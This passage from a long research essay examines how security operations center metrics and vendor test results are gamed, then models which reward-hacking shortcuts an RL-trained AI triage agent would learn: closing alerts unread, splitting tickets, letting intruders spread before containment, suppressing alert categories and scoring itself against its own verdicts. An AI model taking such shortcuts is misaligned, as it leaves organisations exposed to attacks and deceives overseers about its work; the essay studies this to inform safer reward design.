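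The evidence that gaming harms detection is much weaker. Sundaramurthy and colleagues say that analysts stuck doing repetitive tasks deal with the simple threats and ignore more dangerous ones that take skill to find. But they blame the repetitive work rather than gaming, and they don't describe an attack that analysts missed.

None of these studies links a closure target to a missed intrusion. The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target may be an example, but Kokulu and colleagues say it is unknown why the main SOC took no further action after a subsidiary SOC detected and reported the attack. At Capita, the response targets carried no contractual bonus and the SOC was badly understaffed, so overload is the better explanation. At SingHealth, a Singapore healthcare group, staff delayed reporting an attack, which is a different problem from closing alerts too easily.

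The lack of a documented case isn't very reassuring, because wrong closures are hard to find. Even if investigators found one, they would still have to work out whether the analyst was chasing a target, overloaded or mistaken.

A large SOC could settle the question by giving a closure target to a random half of its analysts, keeping everyone's workload the same, and planting attacks among the alerts, as SAIBERSOC does. Suppose the target raised the share of attack alerts that analysts wrongly close from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each half would need to handle about 290 planted attack alerts, or more if some analysts are much better than others. Kersten and colleagues' field study had only 22 attack alerts.

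## How response times and vendors' results are made to look better

A closure count depends on what analysts do with each ticket. A response time also depends on which two timestamps the team uses, how it labels severity and how it averages the times, so the team can lower it without handling any attack differently. Vendors of security products have similar choices when they present their results, and a commercial reason to choose whatever makes their products look better.

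### Changing the record of one intrusion

Suppose a SOC handles 100 alerts in a week. Analysts close 99 false alarms in five minutes each, and the remaining alert comes from an intrusion that takes them 50 hours to contain. The mean response time is about 35 minutes and the median is five, and neither is close to the 50 hours the intrusion took. The median would still be five minutes if containment had taken a year, and the SOC could truthfully say that it dealt with 99% of its alerts within an hour.

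The team can improve the figures further by recording the intrusion differently. In every row of this table, the attacker still has 50 hours.

| Change to the record | Recorded time for the intrusion | Mean of all tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 hours | 35 minutes |
| Late start: the clock starts when an analyst opens a ticket, 30 hours after the alert | 20 hours | 17 minutes |
| Early stop: the clock stops after 4 hours, when an analyst isolates the first of several machines | 4 hours | 7 minutes |
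| Lower severity: the analyst labels the alert "low" | 50 hours, but outside the average for urgent alerts | 35 minutes |
| Splitting: the analyst opens 19 extra tickets that take 10 minutes each | 2 hours 40 minutes on average | 31 minutes |
| Automatic acknowledgement: software accepts every alert on arrival, and the SOC counts that as the response | Seconds | Seconds |

A late start to the response-time clock is often innocent. Some SOCs have no ticket to time until an analyst opens one. Microsoft's study of its Security Copilot also left out the time incidents spent in the queue. But leaving out that time gives a busy team a reason to leave a difficult alert unopened.

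Ticketing software often lets staff pause the clock on a ticket while they wait for a customer or another department. This is fair if the SOC really cannot act, but an analyst who is 55 minutes into a one-hour target can also pause the clock by sending the customer an unnecessary question.

Lowering the severity helps a team most when its response-time targets vary by severity. If urgent alerts have a one-hour target and minor ones have 72 hours, the relabelled intrusion meets its target instead of missing it. Bajko described analysts doing the opposite, labelling minor alerts as critical because critical alerts impressed managers. Whether people raise or lower the severity probably depends on which figure their managers look at.

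Splitting the intrusion into many tickets also raises the ticket count, so a manager who tracks both figures might notice. But at a SOC that rewards closing tickets, the manager may mistake the extra tickets for hard work.

The easiest way to make response times look better is to acknowledge alerts automatically. Rootly, which sells incident management software, admits that on-call engineers can easily improve their time to acknowledge by accepting alerts quickly without dealing with them properly.

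Others who write about running online services also distrust time figures. Di Chiappari, in *Rethinking MTTR*, considers it dangerous to judge a team mainly by MTTR. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the software company Datadog, argue that MTTR and raw incident counts create perverse incentives. Documented cases from SOCs are hard to find, so we know these methods would work but not how often analysts use them.

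A second guide, Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, recommends fixing the start and end points, reporting each severity separately, counting reopened incidents once, leaving out duplicates and false positives, and publishing the median and 90th percentile alongside the mean. These rules would prevent several of the changes in the table. But reporting by severity makes the severity label more important, and leaving out false positives creates a worse problem in a SOC, because the 50-hour intrusion would drop out of the figures if an analyst wrongly dismissed it as a false positive.

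### The delayed report at SingHealth

The breach of SingHealth, a Singapore healthcare group, is an unusually well-documented example of staff delaying the official start of an incident. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, attackers copied the personal details of almost 1.5 million patients and the medication records of about 159,000 of them, including the prime minister. Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), which ran SingHealth's IT, was responsible for reporting and responding to attacks.

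An official inquiry heard 37 witnesses over 22 days, according to Lim (2019), in *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated*. The inquiry's executive summary, which Barnold Law's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019) reproduces, gives this sequence of events:

- On 11 June, IT administrators noticed unauthorised logins to servers connected to the patient database. They saw similar activity on 12, 13 and 26 June.
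- On 27 June, the attacker began copying patient records.
- On 4 July, an administrator noticed suspicious queries to the database, and the IT staff stopped them.
- On 9 July, the senior management of IHiS learned of the attack.
- On 10 July, the national Cyber Security Agency learned of it too, and joint work to contain the attacker began that night.

The inquiry found that the incident response manager delayed his report because he expected management to put more pressure on him and his staff once it knew. It also found evidence of a belief that a false alarm would reflect badly on those who raised it. In *SingHealth cyber attack COI*, Daud (2018) quotes the manager's testimony: "If I report the matter, what do I get?" He answered that more people would chase him for updates. On 6 July he had warned colleagues that there would be "no day, no night" once the incident was escalated.

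The manager was avoiding a reporting trigger, not gaming a published metric. The inquiry's summary doesn't mention any response-time target or bonus, and his stated reason was the extra work and pressure. According to IAPP's *Security incident involved in SingHealth data breach never reported*, he also told the inquiry that the reporting procedure covered only an actual breach or a successful compromise of critical systems. IHiS had no written protocol for reporting attacks, and the inquiry found that staff at several levels lacked the training to recognise what they were seeing.

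Still, the case shows how much a response time depends on its starting point. IHiS and the agency began joint containment about a day after the report to senior management, but 29 days after the first suspicious logins. A target for the shorter time would have given the manager one more reason to delay the report.

The inquiry recommended that response plans state clearly that an attempted compromise is reportable and give a wide range of examples. This seems better than shortening the deadline, because it leaves less room to argue about when the reporting period begins. According to the *Government's response to the report of the COI* (2019), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the government accepted all the findings, and the data protection regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000.

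### Why an honest average can still mislead

Even if nobody alters the timestamps, a change in MTTR may be weak evidence of how well a team is doing. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, tested this at Google with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times to see how often each result occurs. Using incident data from three companies, he simulated a product that always shortened incidents, then checked whether the average showed the improvement.

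The incident counts below come from slides by Nash (2022). The results come from two pieces titled *What are MTTx metrics good for*, one from The Chief I/O and one from Blameless.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the data | 798 | 350 | 2,186 |
| Incidents in 2019 alone | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Simulations in which MTTR got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Simulations in which MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

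The product worked in every simulation, yet at two of the companies MTTR rose in about two simulations out of five, as if the product had made things worse. This happened least often at Company C, which had by far the most incidents.

The reason is that incident durations vary enormously. Suppose a manager compares two groups of *n* incidents, and durations have a standard deviation of *s*. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error, or typical random error, of about

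*s* × √(2/*n*)

If *s* is twice the mean and each group has 100 incidents, the standard error is 28% of the mean. Even if MTTR really improved by 10%, it would appear to get worse about 36% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the manager would need about 2,200 incidents in each group.

This calculation may be too optimistic. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests that if a few long incidents account for most of the total time, the durations may follow a power law, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For some power laws the standard deviation is infinite, so the formula above doesn't apply and the average converges very slowly, if at all.

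Incident durations also appear to be skewed outside Google. Courtney Nash runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of more than 10,000 public reports about software failures from around 600 organisations. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash says the durations at every company look heavily skewed. In repeated trials, Nash cut all the durations in one group by 10% and compared its average with that of an unchanged group. For most companies, the measured improvement varied widely on both sides of 10%, and in many trials the group with the reduced durations had the longer average. The results for one company with thousands of incidents were closer to 10%, but even its average was sometimes wrong.

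The underlying durations are doubtful too. Nash points out that people often disagree about when an incident started or ended, and some records give a negative duration. Companies also choose which incidents to publish. VOID is therefore better evidence that durations are skewed than of how long failures typically last.

These studies concern outages, but Dark Reading's *Why mean time to repair no longer serves* applies Nash's argument to security and warns that MTTR can produce false confidence or needless concern. A SOC has an additional problem. It handles so many alerts that its overall average may be quite stable, but almost all of those alerts are harmless. If the SOC in the invented example raised another 900 false alarms and closed each in five minutes, its mean would fall from 35 minutes to eight, even though nobody had dealt with the intrusion any faster.

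The average response time for real intrusions would measure the right thing, but few SOCs have enough of them. NCSA had eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. With so few, reviewing each one makes more sense than looking for a trend. An average also ignores severity. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) objects that six hours of slow page loading counts as worse than a one-hour total outage. In a SOC, adware left on a laptop for six hours would look worse than an attacker controlling every account for one hour.

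### What managed providers promise

When a managed SOC provider promises in its SLA to respond within 15 minutes, "respond" may mean opening the alert, notifying the customer, or isolating the machine. Only isolating the machine stops the attacker. A buyer can't rank offers such as the 16 that the ICO compared in the Capita case without knowing what each promise covers.

Providers can reasonably defend promising only how soon their analysts will look at an alert, because they control that time. They may not have permission to disconnect a customer's server, and doing so by mistake could halt the customer's business. If the contract defines "response", this is ambiguity at most, not misconduct. It becomes selective presentation if the sales material calls the same promise "containment" or lets the customer assume that containment is included.

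Customers who want faster containment could agree in advance which machines the provider may isolate, then set a separate target for isolating them. They should also ask the provider to report its longest delays. Under an SLA that requires 95% of urgent alerts to get a response within an hour, an alert that waits 61 minutes counts the same as one that waits 58 hours, as one of Capita's did. Once an alert is late, the provider does better on the target by moving on to one it can still answer in time.

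### Selective results in MITRE's evaluations

Buyers can compare security products using tests by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, named after its catalogue of attackers' techniques, testers imitate a real attacker and record what each vendor's product detects. MITRE publishes detailed results but doesn't name a winner, so each vendor can highlight the results that suit it.

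Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains how the 2024 tests worked. Each product first went through the detection rounds. The vendor then had a day to change its configuration, for example by adding detection rules, before a retest. Tests of whether the product could block attacks came last. Retests show what a product can be made to detect, but the vendor already knows what the product missed, so a score that includes them is a weaker measure of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

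Earlier scoring also favoured products that recorded or flagged as much as possible. In 2024, MITRE made three changes that reduced this advantage:

- It added harmless activity that a product was not supposed to flag or block. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) counts 20 such checks in the detection tests and 30 in the blocking tests.
- It reported how many alerts each product raised.
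- It dropped the "telemetry" category, which covered cases where a product had logged an attacker's action without identifying it as suspicious.

ThreatDown's *2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation results* reports an average of more than 60,520 alerts across the 19 vendors. Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation* calls the volume from some of them "ridiculous". A product that catches every step of an attack but hides the detections among tens of thousands of alerts is of limited use to a SOC, and the earlier results would not have shown this problem.

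The new figures also gave vendors new ways to look good. ThreatDown compared its 504 alerts with the mean of 60,520. But the 19 products raised about 1.15 million alerts in total, and a few very noisy ones could account for most of them. If one product had raised a million, the other 18 would have averaged about 8,300. SentinelOne (2024) made a more demanding comparison, reporting 88% fewer alerts than the median vendor.

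Vendors also counted detections in different units. SentinelOne claimed to have identified all 16 steps of the attacks and all 80 substeps. ThreatDown said it had raised an alert at every step. A product could do that by detecting one substep in each step and still miss 64 of the 80 substeps, though both claims sound like 100% detection.

Some of the best results covered only part of the test. Microsoft claimed 100% detection at the technique level, meaning its product identified the method the attacker used, but only for threats to Linux and macOS. The evaluation also covered Windows. Microsoft stated this limit, so the claim is selective but not false.

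Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR Delivers Unmatched 100% Detection in MITRE Evals 2024* (2024) answers the objection about retests by stating that the company's product detected everything without configuration changes or delays. The same post claims "the highest prevention rate among all vendors with zero false positives". This may rank only the vendors that blocked nothing harmless, which would exclude a product that stopped more attacks but had one false positive. Palo Alto Networks calls the absence of false positives a critical distinction, which is fair for a product that can interrupt legitimate work.

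Vendors also criticise one another for this. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* accuses rivals of picking weak competitors for their comparisons, leaving out smaller companies that beat them, and comparing themselves with firms that never took part. Cynet competes with these companies, so buyers should check its accusations against MITRE's public results.

### Antivirus products tuned for the test

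The clearest misconduct by vendors was in antivirus testing. In April 2015 three independent labs, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, issued a joint statement against the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 after finding that the versions it submitted for testing used Bitdefender's detection engine by default. The versions available to most of its users had that engine turned off and Qihoo's own engine turned on. The labs said this gave those users considerably less protection and probably more false positives.

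Users could turn on the Bitdefender engine, but most people never change such settings, which is why the labs normally test products with their defaults. Ordinary customers could therefore learn little about their own protection from a high score for the test version.

Qihoo first acknowledged smaller adjustments, such as detecting tools for pirating software and sending online lookups to servers closer to the labs. After further questions, it confirmed that the engine settings differed too. The labs revoked the certifications and rankings they had given its products that year.

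Qihoo also accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent. The labs found markers containing the names of testing labs in both rivals' products, but initially accepted the companies' explanations and saw no sign of a significant advantage. In May, the labs sanctioned Tencent after finding that it had optimised its products for speed tests in ways that gave ordinary users little benefit and could weaken their protection.

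Qihoo's tested product differed from the one people used, which goes well beyond choosing a favourable figure from an accurate report. Even a buyer who read every detail of the results would have been misled. The labs caught it by comparing the two versions. Buyers of AI tools could ask for a similar check that the model, prompts and settings in a test match those in the product.

### Accuracy and speed claims for AI triage

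Sellers of AI triage tools in 2026 tend to advertise how often their software is right, how quickly it works and how much of the queue it handles. Each figure depends on the denominator the vendor chooses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes its own triage system in enough detail to show how much that choice matters. The system dismissed 1,018 of the 1,247 test alerts, seven of them wrongly, and passed the other 229 to people. Of those 229 alerts, 218 came from attacks.

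The middle column below describes that result in four accurate ways. The last column is for a SOC where one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, assuming the system's error rates stay the same.

| Figure | In the test | With one attack alert in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals that are correct | 99.3% | 99.9997% |
| All decisions that are correct | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Alerts passed to people that are attacks | 95% | 0.9% |
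| Attack alerts passed to people | 96.9% | 96.9% |

A vendor could quote the first figure from a working SOC and the third from a test, and both would look excellent. Only the last figure stays the same when attacks become rarer. It is also the hardest to obtain from a customer's own alerts, because someone has to find the attacks that the software dismissed. If a vendor advertises "accuracy" without saying which of these figures it means, the buyer cannot tell what was measured.

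The Microsoft phishing agent that Bono studied made no mistakes on 93 emails, but with a sample that small, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The gain Bono reported, of up to 6.5 times, was per minute of an analyst's time, so it doesn't mean that the organisation stopped phishing attacks 6.5 times faster.

Vendors can also make software look faster by comparing its working time with the hours that alerts used to wait in a human queue. The same triage system's average of 12.7 seconds per alert covers only the software's working time. It excludes any wait before a person deals with an alert that the software passes on.

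Suppose every alert at a SOC used to take an hour, including the wait. An AI tool now closes 80% of them in 13 seconds, while the other 20%, which include all the attacks, still take an hour. The mean falls to about 12 minutes, so the vendor can truthfully advertise an 80% reduction in MTTR although the response to attacks is no faster.

Analysts with fewer harmless alerts to read could plausibly reach the serious ones sooner, and analysts in the randomised study of Dropzone AI's tool did investigate escalated alerts faster with it. But to show that the response to attacks has improved, a vendor would have to report the time from first alert to containment for attacks alone, along with the number of attacks the software dismissed.

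## Which incentives a trained agent would exploit

Analysts and vendors tend to improve their figures in whatever way is easiest. An agent trained by RL should do the same, though it would not learn all of their tricks. Some tricks earn too little reward, some need permissions the agent lacks, and the agent may never try others during training. A model of a single triage decision helps to identify which tricks it would learn.

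### The price of closing an alert unread

Suppose an agent can either close an alert unread or investigate it. The alert comes from a real attack with probability *p*. Investigating costs *c*, perhaps because the agent could have closed other alerts in the same time, and it always gives the right answer. If the agent closes an attack unread, someone discovers the mistake with probability *d*, and the agent then loses *L*. Any reward for dealing with the alert is the same in both cases and cancels out. On average, investigating pays only if

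*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 0.001, *c* is 1, *d* is 0.1 and *L* is 5,000. The expected charge for closing the alert is 0.5, which is less than the cost of investigating, so training pushes the agent towards closing every alert. But a missed attack harms the organisation whether or not anyone traces it to the closure. The organisation's expected loss is *p* × *L*, or 5 per alert, so it would be better off if the agent investigated at a cost of 1.

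Closing alerts unread is sometimes the right choice. If only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks, as at NCSA, the organisation's expected loss would be 0.5 per alert, and investigating all of them would cost more than it saved. The reward causes a mistake only when *c* lies between the agent's charge and the organisation's loss, here between 0.5 and 5.

Delay reduces the penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 200 steps later has only 13% of its original weight.

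| What happens after a wrong closure | Expected charge for closing | What pays better when *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone always discovers it, at once | 5 | Investigating |
| Someone discovers one in ten, at once | 0.5 | Closing |
| Someone discovers one in ten, 200 steps later | 0.07 | Closing |
| Someone always discovers it, 200 steps later | 0.67 | Closing |

In the last row, the agent does better by closing everything even though every mistake is discovered, so better audits alone would not fix this reward.

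A developer who knew *d* and the delay could compensate by making *L* about 75 times larger, but developers usually don't know them. Also, only one closure in 10,000 would lead to a penalty, so an agent that closed 10,000 alerts in training would have a 37% chance of never receiving one. The formula doesn't show this risk because it gives the long-run average.

The delay can also be much longer than 200 steps. Yang and colleagues found that investigations of successful attacks at NCSA took 53 days on average. If the penalty had to wait for the final report, discounting at 0.99 per step would reduce it to about three millionths of its original size with hourly steps, or to 59% with daily steps. Many simulators also divide training into episodes of fixed length, so the agent receives no penalty for an attack that surfaces after the episode ends. Hicks and colleagues warn that fixed-length episodes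 can bias agents towards short-term wins.

The model treats all alerts alike, but a real agent can see that some are more suspicious than others. It would then investigate any alert whose chance of being an attack exceeds *c*/(*d* × *L*), which is 0.2% with these numbers, or about 1.5% with the delay. The organisation's losses would justify investigating anything above 0.02%. So a capable agent would probably investigate the obvious cases and close too many of the doubtful ones, which would be harder for a manager to notice than closing every alert.

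### Training on analysts' verdicts

Developers can avoid the delay by training on old alerts that analysts have judged. In the model, *d* is then the share of attacks that the analysts recognised. If they recognised 80%, the penalty for closing rises to 4, which makes investigating the better choice for the agent. This is a big improvement, but it doesn't help with the kinds of attack that analysts usually miss. The records list those attacks as harmless, so the agent loses reward for escalating them.

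Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) give an example of such a reward in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. They trained a triage policy on 559,792 alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company. Coverage made up 60% of the reward, speed 20% and avoiding false positives 20%. They set the discount factor to zero, so the policy learned to treat each alert as a separate decision with no later consequences.

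They then tested it on 74,909 later alerts, half of which the company's analysts had judged to be threats. Many alerts were practically identical, so the researchers sorted them into 503 groups and counted the harmless alerts in the groups that the policy ranked highest. The top 32 groups contained none, a perfect score. But across all the alerts, the policy was no better than chance at ranking a threat above a harmless alert (its AUC was 0.488, where chance is 0.5). When the researchers ranked alerts individually, about half of the policy's top 10,487 were harmless, much as in a random selection.

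Ghifiardi and Rachman consider individual rankings unreliable because so many alerts have tied scores. They also say the overall ranking is the wrong test for a policy trained towards a different goal. Both points are reasonable. The experiment still shows that a trained policy can score perfectly on a measure close to its reward while appearing, on another measure, to have learned very little, though it doesn't show that the policy exploited its reward.

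This reward included speed and a low false-positive rate, which are both means of protecting an organisation. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. They construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads an agent to perform badly, judged by what people actually want. Closure counts and response times seem especially prone to this, because an agent can improve them almost without limit.

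### Which shortcuts training would find

A shortcut that pays well is harmless if the agent never tries it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a precise version of this idea, using an equation that biologists developed to describe natural selection. For a behaviour visible in the agent's output,

change in the behaviour's average level = Cov(ω, *s*)

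where *s* measures how far each output shows the behaviour, ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together.

Suppose an agent closes 10% of alerts unread, and one training step makes each unread closure 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, so the share of alerts closed unread rises to 12%. If the agent never closes an alert unread, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero, however large the reward would have been. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation, and found that the equation closely tracked changes in a language model during training.

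A trained agent is therefore likely to exploit a shortcut if it is rewarded quickly, it needs only permissions the agent already has, and an untrained agent sometimes takes it by accident.

Closing an alert unread takes one action, and any triage agent that works alone must be able to close alerts. Microsoft lists the right to manage alerts among the permissions its Phishing Triage Agent requires. Early in training, an agent will close some alerts after little or no investigation, and a reward based on closure rate can reinforce that behavior.

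**Response time.** If every ticket counts towards MTTR, closing alerts unread improves it too. If the clock stops when someone picks up the alert, the agent only has to acknowledge each alert as it arrives, which does little harm if it then investigates properly. If only confirmed incidents count, the agent can improve MTTR by dismissing the alerts that would take longest to resolve. Editing the timestamps would work under any definition, but few agents would have the access to do it or happen to try it.

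If **false-positive rate** means the share of escalated alerts that turn out to be harmless, the agent can lower it by escalating only near-certain attacks. An agent that can edit rules could also suppress whole categories of alert. According to Microsoft's *Phishing Triage Agent*, the company's agent doesn't classify alerts that suppression rules cover. If a SOC scored only classified alerts, an attack hidden by such a rule would never count against the agent.

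**Incidents contained.** The quickest way to contain more incidents is to isolate machines on weak suspicion and count each one. Some products can already do this. Microsoft describes an AI feature that applies controls autonomously during an attack. A worse strategy is to let an intruder spread first. Suppose the agent earns one point for each compromised machine it isolates. Isolating the first machine at once earns one point. Waiting 20 steps until the intruder has reached ten machines earns ten, or about eight after discounting at 0.99 per step. Waiting earns more at any discount factor above about 0.89. A lower factor would discourage waiting but also make the agent give even less weight to attacks that surface late. The scheme that Hicks and colleagues give as typical avoids the problem by deducting points whenever a machine is compromised.

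An agent that is rewarded for ticket count and can open tickets can raise its score by splitting one alert into several tickets, or by opening and closing empty ones. Even a tiny reward per ticket is dangerous because software can repeat this far more often than an analyst could. At 0.01 points per ticket, 500,000 empty tickets would cancel out a 5,000-point penalty for a missed attack.

When the metric is the number of detection rules written, a language model can easily raise it by producing hundreds of near-copies of one rule. The model would need permission to create rules, and the developer would have to include rule-writing in its training. Vendors are moving in this direction. Microsoft, for example, has an agent that creates new alerts by itself.

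The table ranks the shortcuts from likeliest to least likely. The ranking is an inference from the arguments above, not an experimental result.

| Metric | Cheapest high-scoring behaviour | Permissions needed | Would ordinary training find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closure rate | Close alerts unread | Change an alert's status | Almost certainly: one action, paid at once |
| 2. MTTR | Acknowledge or close everything on arrival | Change an alert's status | Almost certainly, for the same reason |
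| 3. False-positive rate | Escalate only near-certain attacks | Classify alerts | Very likely, if missed attacks cost little |
| 4. Incidents contained | Isolate machines on weak suspicion | Isolate machines, disable accounts | Likely in a simulator without ordinary users |
| 5. Ticket count | Split alerts or open empty tickets | Create tickets | Probably, if the agent sometimes opens duplicates |
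| 6. Rules written | Write many near-copies of one rule | Create detection rules | Only if rule-writing is part of training |

The order reflects likelihood and not harm. Suppressing a category of alerts is less likely than acknowledging everything on arrival, but much more dangerous.

Language models may narrow the gap between the top and bottom rows, because a model that can reason about how it is scored doesn't have to find a shortcut by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that paying attention to the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function, so RL should encourage it. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, reasoning about reward comes to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are diverse enough. An agent trained only on one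 company's alert queue would have less diverse training than a general-purpose model.

### How an agent differs from an analyst

Analysts with a closure target still have other motives. Even Adam, the composite analyst who collects closures, forgets his score when an alert interests him. Professional pride and the fear of missing a real attack probably also limit how far people game the target. RL doesn't produce such motives unless the reward includes them or the agent acquired them earlier. But an agent doesn't get bored or tired. Burnout and overload seem to explain many poor closures by people, and neither would affect an agent, even on its thousandth alert in an hour.

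An agent also applies one policy to every alert. Suppose an attack raises five similar alerts, each handled by a different analyst. If each analyst independently has a 50% chance of wrongly closing theirs, the chance that all five are closed is about 3%. A single agent that has learned to close this type of alert will close all five. This consistency also makes the agent's mistakes easier to study, because one wrong closure can lead a reviewer to all the others like it, whereas the reviewer would have to find each analyst's mistake separately.

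Chismon's advice to hide ticket counts from analysts works less well with an agent, because training adjusts its behaviour even if it has no information about how the reward is calculated. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of a fixed wage can't be used to train an agent, because one that receives the same reward for every action learns nothing.

The most serious difference is that an agent may control the records used to score it. Microsoft says in *Security Alert Triage Agent* that its product decides whether alerts are malicious without step-by-step human input and resolves the false alarms itself. If a SOC trained an agent on its record of closed alerts, and the agent had written most of those verdicts, it would be scored mostly against its own judgments. In the model, *d* would fall towards zero. An analyst can also write a false verdict, but usually can't change the detection rules as well.

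This problem can also occur less directly, without access to the rules. Ghifiardi and Rachman found that the category the company's SIEM assigned to an alert predicted the analysts' verdict almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995). They checked that their own code wasn't responsible, but warn that if the company updates its categories using past verdicts, the categories may repeat the analysts' biases. They recommend an audit before anyone uses the system in production.

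Feedback from analysts can be one-sided too. Microsoft's agent can learn from analysts' corrections. If analysts mostly read the alerts that an agent escalates, they will correct many false alarms and very few wrong dismissals. An agent that learned from those corrections would escalate less and less, even if nobody had set a closure target. Microsoft advises customers to give the people who monitor its phishing agent at least the same permissions as the agent, which lets them see what it dismissed but doesn't ensure that they check.

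### Reasons to expect better behaviour

The model's conclusion depends on *c*, which can be very low when a machine investigates. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* cites Microsoft's figures that an analyst needs up to 30 minutes to review a reported email and that 90% of such emails are harmless. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the six methods cost between $0.016 and $0.109 per alert.

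At those prices, closing alerts unread makes little financial sense. Suppose one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack and each missed attack costs $10.22 million, the average for a breach in the United States. Even if someone discovered only one mistake in a thousand, the expected charge for closing an alert would be about $1, more than nine times the cost of the most expensive investigation. Most missed attacks would cost far less than an average breach, but the charge would still exceed the cost of investigating if missed attacks cost a ninth as much on average.

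This is a good argument if the reward measures costs in money. It doesn't help if the reward counts closures per hour, because even a 12-second investigation takes longer than none. The total bill may also matter. For the nearly 14,000 alerts a day that NCSA's staff had to handle, the most expensive method would cost about $1,500 a day, or $560,000 a year. A manager who wanted to reduce that bill might ask the developer to penalize the agent for each search, and then *c* would no longer be close to zero.

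Even when investigating an alert takes little effort, escalating it still takes up an analyst's time. Suppose the agent receives no penalty for investigating but a penalty of 1 for escalating. It would then investigate every alert, but it would still dismiss any that had less than a 0.2% chance of being an attack after investigation. That threshold is ten times the correct one. The harm would be much smaller than before, because a good investigation should raise the estimated probability of most real attacks well above either threshold. The agent would be most likely to miss attacks that leave little evidence.

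Developers can also leave *c* out of the reward. In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask useful questions during triage. At each stage of a recorded investigation, several stronger models suggested what to do next. Another model turned their suggestions into a checklist of findings worth looking for, and a panel of three models ranked the findings by importance. The small model earned reward for questions that targeted these findings, with most of the weight on the top few. The reward included no penalty for extra questions or wrong verdicts.

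On a set of alerts about attackers who had got inside a network, full investigation achieved an F1 score of 0.731, compared with 0.515 for judging the alert in one step. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) An agent trained this way has no incentive to close alerts quickly. It could probably still exploit its reward, because it earns credit for targeting a finding without having to establish it. The easiest way to score well would be to mention as many important-sounding findings as possible. That would waste some time but is much safer than closing alerts unread.

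Language models also start with norms from their earlier training. Their training data includes a great deal about how careful analysts work, and their developers have usually trained them to be honest and helpful. If a model almost never closes an alert unread, RL has few chances to reinforce that behaviour. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post on a research forum, uses a simple simulation to explore how a model's starting tendencies affect what it learns, including a "rich-get-richer" effect. If careful triage starts out far more common than closing alerts unread, it may stay that way. But by Soubki and colleagues' equation, a rare behaviour still becomes more common if it consistently gets more reward than the alternatives, so good norms may only delay the problem when the reward favours closing alerts.

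Norms may not be enough even when agents aren't rewarded for closing alerts. The agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* had no such reward, yet four of the five standard methods found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

Microsoft (2026) says its phishing agent, a product already in use, identifies 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as analysts working alone. In Bono's experiment, however, that figure measured analysts' productivity, not the share of attacks caught. It is also little evidence of what happens when an agent is rewarded for closing alerts, because Microsoft describes its agent as learning from analysts' feedback rather than from the number of alerts it closes.

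On balance, easy investigation and good norms make it unlikely that a well-designed agent would close every alert without reading it, but they don't make it safe to reward closures or speed directly.

### Attackers who exploit the metric

An attacker who knows which metric a SOC rewards can try to exploit it, most simply by flooding the queue with harmless alerts. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested this attack against an RL system under consideration for SOCs run by US defence agencies. Each hour, the system set the number of extra inspections to pay for, first through overtime and then by calling in more analysts. It didn't judge the alerts themselves, and the study predates language-model agents.

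The simulated SOC normally received 1,919 alerts an hour and could inspect at most 1,920, so it had almost no slack. The system could buy up to 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks. Its reward effectively depended only on the backlog and took no account of missed attacks. The penalty began when the average wait reached one hour and was highest from four hours upwards.

The researchers trained a second RL agent to play the attacker. It could see the backlog and the defender's remaining budget, and it chose when to send extra alerts. They ran each version 500 times.

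| Attacker's resources | Effect on the average wait |
|---|---|
| Same budget as the defender, with a daily limit | Never above two hours |
| Same budget, no daily limit | Never above three hours |
| 10% more than the defender, with a daily limit | Above four hours for 22% of the time |
| Daily limit, but alerts in batches of 30 instead of 60 | Above four hours for 12% of the time |

The researchers were surprised by how well the defender performed against an attacker with the same budget. They also proved that if analysts work at a constant rate and the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's, a simple rule can keep the backlog under control with high probability. The budget condition favors the defender, since sending a suspicious packet usually takes fewer resources than inspecting the alert it raises.

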